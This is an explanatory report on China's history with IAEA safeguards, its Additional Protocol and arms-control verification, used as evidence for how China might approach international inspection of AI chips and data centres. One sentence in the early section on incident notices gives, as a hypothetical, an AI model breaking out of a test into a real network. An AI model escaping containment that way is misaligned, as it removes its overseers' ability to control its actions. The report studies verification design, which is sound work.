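# China's record with IAEA safeguards and arms-control verification as a guide to its stance on AI inspection

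## What an inspection regime does, and what inspecting AI would involve

China and the United States lead the world in advanced AI, so an international limit on the technology would mean little to other governments unless they could check what was happening in both Chinese and American data centres. No government has yet agreed to such a limit, so there is no experience with AI itself to show whether China would allow inspection. The closest evidence is from other fields. Since 1984 China has had to decide how far to open its civilian nuclear plants, test sites, chemical factories, laboratories and weapons programmes to inspection, and its decisions have varied by field.

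The Chinese and US governments are already talking about AI risk, though not about inspectors. On 19 November 2026, President Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should communicate more on AI safety and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that does not mention inspection. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Part of the difficulty is distrust that the other side would show restraint. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause too, a remark quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without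 Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring data centres.

### How inspection works

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement. It usually begins with a declaration, in which the state reports what it has and where. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that even false declarations help, because a cheat has to supply details that inspectors can contradict. If Russia declared only a national total of its missiles, an outsider would need to know about many bases to prove it wrong. If Russia declared a figure for each base, visiting one might be enough.

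A routine inspection is a planned visit to a declared site, made without any accusation. The best-known examples are those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-related body in Vienna that applies nuclear safeguards. These safeguards use accounts, seals, cameras and inspections to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors count items, weigh containers, take samples for the laboratory and compare the results with the operator's books. They visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. According to Baker, the agency aims for a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared plant.

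Remote monitoring covers the time between inspectors' visits. If a seal is intact and a camera has recorded nobody near a store of plutonium, inspectors can still rely on their last count. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties and finds that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly.

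Inspecting declared facilities does not reveal secret ones. In the early 1990s Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon by using undeclared facilities, while the safeguards system concentrated on declared ones. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which adds reporting duties and, in its standard form, gives inspectors wider access. States also rely on their own satellites, sensors and other remote collection, known as national technical means, which need no permission from the country under observation. Satellite evidence is often ambiguous, though, and an intelligence agency may not want to reveal how it knows something.

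A challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another of a breach, is meant to settle doubts about compliance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how, under the chemical weapons treaty, the host can have as little as twelve hours' notice and may not refuse. In practice, making an accusation has diplomatic consequences for the accuser, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator.

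With all of these methods, evidence that reassures the other side may also reveal something the host wants to keep secret. The usual compromise is managed access, under which the host may shroud equipment or restrict routes as long as inspectors still get an answer. Under START I, a treaty between Washington and Moscow on long-range nuclear arms, hosts typically escorted inspectors throughout, controlled their travel and supplied some of their instruments, which the inspectors could test for sabotage. Compromise does not always work. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared exposing proprietary information, so refusal on grounds of secrecy is not unique to China.

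The trade-off is probably harsher for AI, because a trained model is a file and anyone who copies it has the product, whereas a visitor to a reactor hall cannot carry the reactor away.

### Five questions for every case

Treaties that provide for "inspection" can have little else in common. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors and whether visits happen automatically. START I scores about 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention about 19. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so the gap between the scores matters more than the exact figures. Five questions cover most of the same differences, and they can be answered for each of the Chinese cases.

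1. What is covered? An agreement may reach every nuclear plant in a country or only a handful, and inspectors cannot vouch for anything outside its scope.
2. Who chooses the site? China's nuclear safeguards rest on a voluntary offer agreement, under which the state lists civilian facilities and the agency picks from the list, as the IAEA (2021) explains. Other systems let inspectors name a place that the host never listed.
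3. Who can trigger a visit? It may be the calendar, the inspectorate's own judgement or another state's accusation, and some treaties require a vote before anyone travels.
4. What may the host withhold? The answer ranges from a covered control panel to a whole building.
5. Do rivals carry the same burden? The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and does not oblige them to accept safeguards, though all five have made voluntary offers, according to the Arms Control Association. Nearly everyone else must accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

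The last question may matter most between hostile powers. Wan and colleagues found that treaties on more dangerous weapons tend to have stronger verification, but there were many exceptions, which the politics of the negotiation better explained. The highest verification scores went mostly to treaties between Washington and Moscow, where each side had an equal interest in seeing what the other was doing.

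### What inspecting AI could involve

AI inspection means any arrangement by which outsiders check a state's AI chips, data centres, training runs or models against a commitment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections, and four rely on mechanisms inside the chips. The main measures can be roughly ordered from mild to very intrusive.

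An incident notice is a message from one government to another that something has gone wrong, such as a model breaking out of a test and into a real network. The sender decides what to disclose, and no inspectors visit. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that China and the United States had agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

Declarations of large training runs require more. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Four of the eight proposals specify the size of runs a state would have to report or forgo. All four would forbid runs above a ceiling, which ranges from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and three would also license or monitor runs starting at a lower threshold, which ranges from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>. The thousandfold spread in both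 ranges suggests how unsettled the subject is.

In an outside model test, evaluators who do not work for the developer give a model set tasks before its wide release, perhaps to measure how much it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Running the test may be easier than checking the developer's declarations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) stress in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier must also establish that the declared model came from the declared computation, and that no other large computation went unreported. Otherwise, a developer could submit a harmless model and keep a dangerous one.

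Visits to listed data centres come closest to nuclear safeguards. Inspectors would compare the chips in the racks with a register and measure power, heat and network traffic. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also provides for rerunning declared workloads to check whether they match the operator's report. Some of this could be done remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspection of a data centre as relatively invasive only during setup.

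Monitoring built into chips would need fewer inspectors on site but would operate much closer to secret information. The chip would keep traces of its computations for confidential analysis later. Baker and colleagues expect this to give the clearest view of how chips are used, but they also list severe security problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust. A Chinese operator would have to believe that the reporting function in an American-designed chip was not also a channel for spying, and an American operator would have the same worry about a Chinese-designed chip. Devices outside the chip, such as power sensors and taps on network cables, could avoid part of that problem and could be added to older hardware. As of mid-2025, many of these technologies did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

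Inspections on suspicion are the most intrusive, because the host does not choose the site, which might be military. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest letting anomalies in monitoring data trigger such visits automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verifying many kinds of AI agreement is likely feasible, even at short notice, given substantial political will and some participation by the monitored country. China's attitude therefore matters, because few of the measures other than satellite monitoring work without the host country's cooperation.

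### Why computing power is the usual thing to count

Most of the proposals involve counting chips, or the computation they perform, for much the same reason that the IAEA counts uranium and plutonium. Baker explains that getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and that inspectors can track the material because it is rare and gives off radiation. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in buildings with conspicuous power supplies and cooling, whereas data, code and know-how leave far fewer physical traces.

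The chips also depend on very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. An inspectorate could therefore track chips from the factory onward. But all of these firms have their headquarters outside mainland China, so Beijing might well see a count that starts at those factories as one that its rivals control, which bears on the fifth question above.

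Larger data centres are easier for outsiders to find without help. Satellites can reliably detect those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hotel or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and they attribute another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Concealment is getting easier because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if nobody can find the hidden sites, the system will cover only the computing power that its members choose to show.

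Counting chips also doesn't show what they are for. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector would therefore sometimes have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while a chemical inspector can often just check whether a substance is present.

### China's main steps, 1984 to 2026

Most of the nuclear dates below come from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the IAEA. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* covered the 1985 offer, and the IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of exports and imports of nuclear material* (1991) reproduces the 1991 letter. The AI sources are Fudan University, Sixth Tone, Xinhua, Wasil and colleagues, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

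| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 1984 | Joins the IAEA |
| November 1984 | Joins the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) |
| September 1985 | Offers to place some civilian nuclear installations under safeguards |
| September 1988 | Concludes its safeguards agreement with the IAEA (in force September 1989) |
| November 1991 | Undertakes to report its nuclear material exports and imports to the IAEA |
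| March 1992 | Joins the NPT |
| January 1993 | Signs the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC); ratifies it in April 1997 |
| September 1996 | Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which it has not ratified |
| December 1998 | Signs an Additional Protocol (in force March 2002) |
| November 2023 | Joins the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks; agrees with the United States to open an AI dialogue |
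| May 2024 | Holds the first round of that dialogue in Geneva |
| July 2025 | Proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization |
| July 2026 | Signs the agreement that founds the organisation, in Shanghai |
| September 2026 | Agrees with the United States on a new AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Xi calls for AI to remain under human control at his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen |

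### Evidence, but not proof

A decision about reactors in the 1980s can bear on one about data centres in the 2020s because both involve the same trade-off: a government gives up some secrecy and control to give others more reason to believe it. If China has handled that trade-off in similar ways across several technologies and decades, the pattern is useful evidence of how it might approach AI inspection. Its actions deserve more weight than its statements, since a government can praise cooperation while giving up almost no secrecy or control. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, so even modest early terms matter because they can lead to stronger ones.

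Yet the cases are few, and they span forty years in which China went from a minor nuclear power to the main rival of the United States. China's legal position also made some of its choices easier. The NPT allows it to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors at its power reactors are not checking whether it has a bomb. An AI limit would bind China itself, in a technology it prizes. The inspectors might also work for a rival government instead of an international body. The IAEA and the OPCW, which inspects under the CWC, send international civil servants, but 95% of the inspection arrangements in two-party treaties use officials of the other side, by the count of Andersson Sundén and colleagues. China's acceptance of IAEA inspectors is therefore only a rough guide to whether it would accept American ones.

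China's answer would also depend on what the United States offered to open in return and on how frightened both governments were. Baker judged in 2023 that states would tolerate a smaller verification burden for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security ranked low among their concerns, but added that this could change. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 pushed rival governments into serious nuclear negotiations, and a bad enough AI accident might push them into similar negotiations over AI.

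## Joining the IAEA and offering civilian reactors for inspection

China now admits IAEA inspectors, but it rejected the safeguards system for twenty years after exploding its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. When the NPT opened for signature in 1968, Beijing denounced it as a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to keep their nuclear monopoly, even though the treaty would have recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state. It called safeguards discriminatory because they bound only countries without the bomb. The People's Republic had played no part in writing these rules, since the government in Taiwan held China's seats at the United Nations and the IAEA until 1971.

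China's interests shifted with the economic reforms that began in 1978. The growing coastal economy needed electricity, and the government wanted to buy foreign reactors as well as build its own. Foreign sellers wanted assurance that China would not use their technology for military purposes or pass it on. IAEA membership also offered technical help and status, including a place on the Board of Governors, the 35-state body that judges whether other countries are complying with their safeguards agreements. China joined on 1 January 1984 and took a seat on the Board the same year, but neither step gave inspectors access to the country.

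On 24 September 1985, the Chinese delegate Zhou Ping surprised the IAEA's annual conference in Vienna by offering civilian reactors for inspection. China had signed a nuclear trade agreement with the United States two months earlier, and Western diplomats told the Los Angeles Times that they saw the offer as a way to raise confidence in China's ambitious civilian programme. The example of other nuclear powers may also have influenced China. Inspectors had first visited a Soviet plant the month before, leaving China the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states with nothing open to them.

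The offer committed China to little at the time. Zhou named no plant and promised to open some of them only "at an appropriate time". China had no working nuclear power station, and its first, at Qinshan, did not supply the grid until December 1991. China and the IAEA took three years to negotiate an agreement, which was signed on 20 September 1988 and came into force on 18 September 1989. China accepted some other nuclear commitments faster. It signed the conventions on accident notification and emergency assistance on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and ratified both within a year, according to the IAEA.

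China's safeguards agreement had already been in force for two and a half years when China joined the NPT in March 1992. The treaty committed China not to help other countries get nuclear weapons and to require safeguards on its nuclear exports to them. It did not bring more inspectors into China, where safeguards remained voluntary. China had probably accepted safeguards because it wanted trade and international standing. But the United States held back reactor exports until 1998, largely because of worries about China's nuclear dealings with Pakistan and Iran that inspections at Chinese power stations could not settle.

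### How the agreement works

The IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), the French text of the agreement, has 90 articles. The preamble states that the purpose of China's offer "necessarily" differs from that of safeguards in states without nuclear weapons. It adds that the agency should spend no more on inspecting China than this limited purpose requires.

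China draws up a list of peaceful nuclear facilities and may add or remove facilities as it sees fit. The agency may select only from this list. China has no right to veto a selection, which takes effect as soon as China receives notice of it.

China must report all the nuclear material at a facility within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agency selects it. It must also describe the plant, including its layout, the flow of material and the operator's accounting methods. If China considers some design information especially sensitive, it can insist that the agency examine it inside China and leave the documents there. China then reports every change in the stock, normally within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurred, and keeps the underlying records for at least five years.

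Inspectors check the accounts against the material itself. The agreement divides each plant into areas, and for each one the calculation is:

book stock = opening stock + receipts and production − shipments, consumption and other removals

inventory difference = book stock − measured stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 50 and ships 45. It should have 105 tonnes on its books. If inspectors can account for only 104.8, they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the missing 0.2 tonnes. They may make their own measurements, test the operator's instruments and obtain duplicate samples. They need China's prior agreement to install cameras or attach seals.

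The agreement caps routine inspections in inspector-days, each of which gives one inspector access for up to eight hours. A reactor of any significant size can receive up to 50 inspector-days. For a plant that enriches uranium to 5% or less, the limit is 100 + 0.4 × E, where E is the plant's stock or annual output, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A plant producing 100 tonnes a year at 4% would have an E of 100,000 × 0.04², or 160, and could receive up to 164 inspector-days. The limits are much higher for plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, starting at 450 inspector-days.

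On a routine visit, inspectors may enter only the "strategic points" that the two sides have agreed for that plant. They normally give a week's notice for a reactor or a low-enrichment plant, and 24 hours for a plant with more sensitive material. The agency may also make some routine inspections unannounced, though where possible it should tell China roughly when to expect them. Chinese officials may accompany inspectors but must not delay them. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to the staff.

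China can also object to any inspector, before or after appointment. If repeated objections impede inspections, the agency's Director General refers the matter to the Board. In exceptional circumstances China may demand tighter limits on access, but it must work out with the agency how inspectors can still do their job. Inspectors need China's consent to see additional places or information, although the Board can call for urgent action if it considers this essential.

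### How China can take material out

The IAEA's standard agreement for NPT members without nuclear weapons, in use since the early 1970s, gives the host many of the same protections. Japan, for example, can also object to an inspector or send an escort. The two agreements differ more in what they cover and how a state can leave them.

The standard comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts as long as the state belongs to the NPT, and the IAEA checks that none of the country's peaceful nuclear material goes into weapons. China's agreement covers only material in selected facilities, and inspectors check only that none has left except as the agreement allows.

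The agreement lets China withdraw material from a selected facility by giving notice of the date, amount and composition. Safeguards on the material end when it is withdrawn, and China need not give a reason or promise that the material will stay in peaceful use. China can also remove the whole facility from its list, in which case safeguards on the material inside end on the date China specifies. China should give notice in advance, except in exceptional circumstances. Either side may end the agreement on six months' notice if, after consulting the other, it decides that the agreement no longer serves its purpose.

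Foreign suppliers have some protection against this. If another agreement requires safeguards on particular material in China, China may ask the IAEA to apply them under the 1988 agreement. China may substitute other material of equivalent quantity and composition, but the total under safeguards must never fall below what the other agreement requires. This clause supports the view that China wanted inspection partly to make imports easier, because one set of inspectors could satisfy several sellers.

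If inspectors cannot confirm that nuclear material has stayed where it should, the IAEA's Board can tell China to put this right, and can report China to the UN Security Council if it fails to do so. But China has a veto there, so it could block any sanctions.

These rules limit what the agency's yearly findings can establish. For 2024, the IAEA found no sign of undeclared withdrawals in any of the five nuclear-weapon states, according to the annual review published by Hiroshima Prefecture (2026). The agency concluded that safeguarded material in selected facilities had either remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow. This conclusion would still hold if a state had given proper notice and then sent the material to a weapons plant. For 2022, Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) records that the agency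 ruled out withdrawals of any kind only in France, Russia and the United Kingdom. China, the United States or both therefore seem to have withdrawn material that year, as they were entitled to do.

### Thirty facilities offered, two under safeguards

China has submitted 30 facilities for safeguards, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (April 2026). They include pressurised-water reactors, a heavy-water reactor, research reactors, a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, an enrichment plant and a production line for nuclear fuel.

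The IAEA has selected very few of the facilities China has offered for inspection. Its list for 2023 names two: the high-temperature reactor at Rongcheng in Shandong province and an enrichment plant in Shaanxi province. Its figures for 2024, published in July 2025, again show one power reactor and one enrichment plant. Hiroshima for Global Peace notes that the 2019 list also included a research reactor. Either China or the agency could have removed it, so the drop from three to two is not in itself evidence that China was becoming less open to inspection.

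States with comprehensive agreements have far more facilities on the 2023 list: 126 in Japan, 65 in Germany and 46 in South Korea, counting plants that are planned or being dismantled. Taiwan has 15. China's total, however, is typical for a nuclear-weapon state.

| State | Civilian facilities open to selection | Facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 30 that it has listed | 2: a power reactor and an enrichment plant |
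| France | 17 subject to regular IAEA inspection | 3: a fuel plant, a reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant |
| Russia | Some that it has listed | 1: a storage site |
| United Kingdom | All, apart from national-security exclusions | 3: an enrichment plant and two storage sites |
| United States | All | 1: a storage site |

Most of the gap between 30 and two therefore seems to come from the agency's budget and priorities. The United States offers all its civilian plants for inspection, and the IAEA has selected one. In France, inspectors made ten visits in 2024 and spent 61 person-days at three facilities, two of which handle plutonium. Under the formula in China's agreement, the ceiling for one plutonium plant would be at least 450 person-days. The agency evidently limits its inspections in nuclear-weapon states even where it has wide access.

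The IAEA has good reason not to check every Chinese power reactor, because inspections in China are not meant to rule out a bomb. Checking them all would take inspectors away from countries where the agency must verify all nuclear material. It carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to China Daily's *China calls on IAEA to back peaceful nuclear cooperation, diplomacy on Iran* (2026). The 1988 agreement also calls for restraint in spending and requires the agency to bear the costs of its own work.

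China's reluctance is easier to see in what it leaves off the list. The agency cannot select a military plant, because the agreement does not cover the weapons programme. Even among civilian sites, the ministry mentions only one of China's several enrichment plants and no reprocessing plant, where operators separate plutonium from used fuel, though its wording allows for facilities it does not name. It is also hard to tell how many of China's more than 50 power reactors the 30 facilities cover, because one facility in the IAEA's records may contain two reactors. In Britain and the United States, by contrast, civilian sites are open to inspection unless the government excludes them.

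If an AI agreement copied the Chinese arrangement, inspectors might be free to choose any data centre on a list, but Beijing would decide what was on it. A long list could also look more impressive than it was if the inspectorate could afford to visit only two sites.

China once complained that safeguards were unequal, and other countries now make the same complaint about the five nuclear-weapon states, including China. At NPT meetings in 2023 and 2025, members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called on all five to accept safeguards on the same terms as everyone else. None of the five has agreed.

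### Cooperation at two plants

The plants the agency did select show how China behaves when inspection suits it. Russia supplied centrifuges for the Shaanxi enrichment plant in the 1990s, and Russian, Chinese and IAEA experts worked out together how to inspect it. Enrichment is among the most sensitive civilian nuclear activities because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. The centrifuge design is also secret, and in this case the secret was partly Russia's.

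The 1988 agreement includes ways to protect such secrets. At China's request, the agency can draw a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without studying the machinery. At an enrichment plant, they can weigh and sample the uranium cylinders that arrive and the enriched product and leftover material that leave, then compare the totals to see whether any uranium is missing. This is possible because nuclear material has weight and leaves the plant in containers. An AI model is a file, so measurements at the boundary would be harder to rely on.

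Most power reactors burn fuel in large assemblies with serial numbers, which inspectors can count. A pebble-bed reactor like the one at Rongcheng instead holds hundreds of thousands of fuel balls, each about the size of a tennis ball, that move through the core while it runs. Counting and identifying each ball would be impractical, so inspectors need other ways to track their flow.

After the IAEA selected the reactor at Rongcheng, it and China developed a safeguards plan for it, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls a significant contribution to the agency's capabilities. The ministry has an interest in saying so, but the benefit is plausible, because the agency will have to inspect such reactors if China or anyone else sells them to countries without nuclear weapons, and it can learn how at Rongcheng. China also benefits, since a reactor with a tested inspection method should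 be easier to export.

China has also helped with the technical side of safeguards. It joined the IAEA's member-state support programme in 2007 and has worked on inspection tools and on errors in measuring nuclear material. One or more of its laboratories analyse samples for the IAEA, and China and the agency run a joint training centre for safeguards and nuclear security. This work gives Chinese specialists influence over inspection methods and close knowledge of them, without opening any more Chinese sites to inspection. It is better evidence that China would join research on verifying AI than that it would let inspectors into more data centres.

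### Judging inspections elsewhere

China's attitude to inspection on the IAEA Board depends a good deal on whose plants are at issue. It voted with Western governments in 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council, but it has since grown much more wary of pressure. Li (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song on NPT Safeguards Agreement*, argued in March that the agency's staff and Iran should settle their differences through dialogue. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June, Li (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song under the agenda item 6(f)*, condemned the attacks on plants under safeguards and announced that China would vote against a Western resolution on Iran, which the Board nevertheless adopted in November. Li still welcomed the inspectors' return to undamaged sites, and China pledged a further 1.35 million yuan for the agency's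 work in Iran, so it did not oppose inspection itself. China takes almost the opposite approach to AUKUS, the partnership under which Britain and the United States will help Australia, which has no nuclear weapons, to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Safeguards rules allow a state to remove submarine fuel from normal inspection, and China wants a process open to all governments to deal with this. Its UN envoy Sun Lei said in October 2026 that the project contravenes the purpose of the NPT, as China Daily reported. The dispute with Iran concerns existing obligations, while AUKUS raises a question that no one has yet had to settle under the rules, but China still wants the agency's staff to handle a friendly state's case quietly and every government to examine a project of its rivals. The United States and its partners have the opposite preferences, as they press Iran through the Board and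 prefer to settle AUKUS with the agency's staff.

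## The Additional Protocol and plutonium reports

IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's undeclared facilities before the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 the agency found that North Korea had diverted plutonium at a declared reactor and hidden the work when inspectors were present, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024). The agency responded to both failures with a reform called Programme 93+2. Existing safeguards agreements did not clearly give it the powers that many of the reform's measures needed, so in 1996 its Board set up a committee to draft a standard Additional Protocol. The Board approved the text on 15 May 1997. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists 143 states with a protocol in force by the end of 2024. China is one of them, but its protocol omits most of the provisions that make the standard one powerful.

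### What the standard protocol adds

*The IAEA Additional Protocol after the 2010 NPT Review* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, identifies an expanded declaration and complementary access as the protocol's two main features. Complementary access is the right to visit places beyond declared nuclear facilities.

The declaration covers things a hidden programme would need before it had any bomb material. A state reports its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling waste. It also reports uranium mines, factories that make sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised goods. It supplies a map of each nuclear site and describes the use and contents of every building there.

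Complementary access lets inspectors check whether the declaration leaves anything out. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can look around, read records, measure radiation and wipe surfaces for dust, which a laboratory can test for traces of undeclared work with uranium or plutonium. Inspectors must choose places selectively rather than work through the whole declaration systematically. They need the Board's approval and must consult the state before taking samples across a wide area.

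### How China negotiated

States without nuclear weapons did not want to take on these duties alone. *The Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a history based on the committee's records, describes a link between what the five nuclear-weapon states would accept and what countries such as Germany and Japan would. In October 1996 Belgium proposed that each nuclear-weapon state identify the measures it could apply. The United States, Britain and France at least partly supported the idea, while China opposed it.

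By January 1997 the five nuclear-weapon states had agreed among themselves on a text under which each would choose its own measures. Australia wanted them to consult the IAEA before choosing. China and Russia asked the committee to delete this requirement, and the final version omits it. China also tried to remove "efficiency", which covered practical matters such as visas for inspectors, from the aims the measures should serve. The United States, Japan, Britain and France objected, and the word stayed.

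Each of the five then told the Board what it would accept. The United States offered the whole protocol except where national security was directly involved. Britain and France offered a narrower version that included complementary access. China and Russia tied their offers to dealings with states that lacked nuclear weapons and left out complementary access. The history concludes that the Board could not have reached consensus without commitments from all five, so China made a concession that other governments valued. But China decided for itself how much to concede, and it had resisted even having to ask the inspectorate's opinion first.

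In a paper for the 2000 NPT Review Conference (United Nations, 2000), China claimed to have made important contributions to the standard text. It described its own obligation as a duty to declare relevant information about nuclear cooperation with states without nuclear weapons.

### China's protocol, article by article

China reached agreement with the IAEA on its Additional Protocol in August 1998 and signed it on 31 December. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009), from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, gives the most detailed comparison of each state's protocol with the standard one.

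| Article | What the standard protocol requires or allows | China's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 2.a.i | Reports on government-backed fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material | Omitted |
| 2.a.ii | Agreed operating details that would make safeguards more effective or efficient | Omitted |
| 2.a.iii | A map of each site and a description of every building | Omitted |
| 2.a.iv to viii, and x | Reports on makers of sensitive equipment, uranium mines, raw uranium and thorium, exempted material, certain wastes and ten-year plans | Only for work done for or with states without nuclear weapons |
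| 2.a.ix | Reports on exports of specialised goods, and confirmation of imports on request | Omitted at least in part |
| 2.b | Information on fuel-cycle research outside government control | Only for work with states without nuclear weapons, and only on request |
| 4 to 8 | Complementary access, including managed access | Omitted |
| 9 | Wide-area environmental sampling | Omitted |
| 10 | IAEA reports to the state on its activities and conclusions | Omitted |
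| 3, and 11 to 18 | Deadlines, appointment of inspectors, visas, communications, confidentiality and legal terms | Same as the standard text |

It is unclear how much of Article 2.a.ix China omits. Uribe and colleagues write that China omits it, but do not list it among the omissions in their summary table. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies records that China must report nuclear imports from and exports to states without nuclear weapons. Perhaps China dropped only the part that would let the IAEA ask it to confirm imports of specialised equipment.

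The omission of Articles 4 to 9 matters most because it means inspectors cannot use China's protocol to enter any building or take any sample. Every inspection inside China therefore depends on the 1988 voluntary offer agreement. The protocol also does not require China to report purely domestic work, such as a new enrichment hall built with its own technology for its own use. China did keep the articles on visas and the appointment of inspectors, which could make visits under the 1988 agreement easier to arrange.

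Leaving out complementary access is defensible, because its main purpose is to rule out undeclared nuclear work, and inspectors could never rule that out in a state with a lawful weapons programme. Even Spain, which wanted the nuclear-weapon states to take on some of the new duties, told the committee that clandestine work could arise only in countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Russia added that inspecting the vast number of nuclear sites in the five nuclear-weapon states would cost far too much.

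Neither argument fully explains China's choice, because the United States, Britain and France faced the same facts and still allowed some access. They wanted to share part of the burden, and visits to their plants could give inspectors practice. China evidently did not think those benefits were worth the access inspectors would gain.

### The five nuclear-weapon states compared

None of the five nuclear-weapon states has adopted the standard protocol unchanged. Britain replaced its first protocol at the end of 2020. The current text (UK government, 2024) covers research done for or with a state without nuclear weapons, as well as research "otherwise relevant to" one. The entry below on British wide-area sampling describes the earlier protocol.

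| State | In force | What it reports | Complementary access | Wide-area sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 28 March 2002 | Work for or with states without nuclear weapons | No | No |
| France | 30 April 2004 | Work for or with states without nuclear weapons | Yes, in narrower form | No |
| United Kingdom | 30 April 2004; new protocol 31 December 2020 | Work for, with or relevant to states without nuclear weapons | Yes, in narrower form | Only to help detect undeclared work in a state without nuclear weapons |
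| Russia | 16 October 2007 | Work for or with states without nuclear weapons, unless reporting would harm security or the national interest | No | No |
| United States | 6 January 2009 | Everything in the standard text, subject to a national security exclusion | Yes, subject to the same exclusion | Yes, subject to the same exclusion |

China's and Russia's protocols are therefore the most restrictive of the five. The American protocol is the broadest, but it lets the United States refuse access to any activity, place or information of "direct national security significance" without justifying the refusal to the IAEA. This exclusion protects everything under the Department of Defense, and Uribe and colleagues note that in theory the United States could use it to block complementary access entirely. The United States may also use managed access to protect military secrets. China's protocol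 has no national security exclusion, but China has little need for one because the protocol gives inspectors no access.

China and the Western states have differed less in practice than on paper. As of about 2020, the United States was the only nuclear-weapon state that had hosted a complementary access visit, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace. Britain and France had given the IAEA the right to make such visits, but it had not used that right. Even so, American officials had to declare national laboratories and prepare them for visitors, which Chinese officials did not have to do.

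China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China was the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol into force, and the IAEA list confirms it. Uribe and colleagues say in their main text that Russia's protocol entered into force on 16 February 2000, but their table gives 16 October 2007. The earlier date cannot be right, because the IAEA's Board did not approve Russia's protocol until 21 March 2000 and Russia signed it the next day. RIA Novosti's *Putin signs law on ratification of additional protocol with IAEA* (2007) reported that President Vladimir Putin did not sign the ratification law until October 2007.

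China had little to prepare, which made it easier to be first to bring its protocol into force. The United States signed in June 1998 but took more than ten years to bring its own into force, and Uribe and colleagues suggest that preparing sites for visits may explain the delay. But Russia's protocol was about as limited as China's and took seven and a half years, so China deserves some credit for finishing in just over three.

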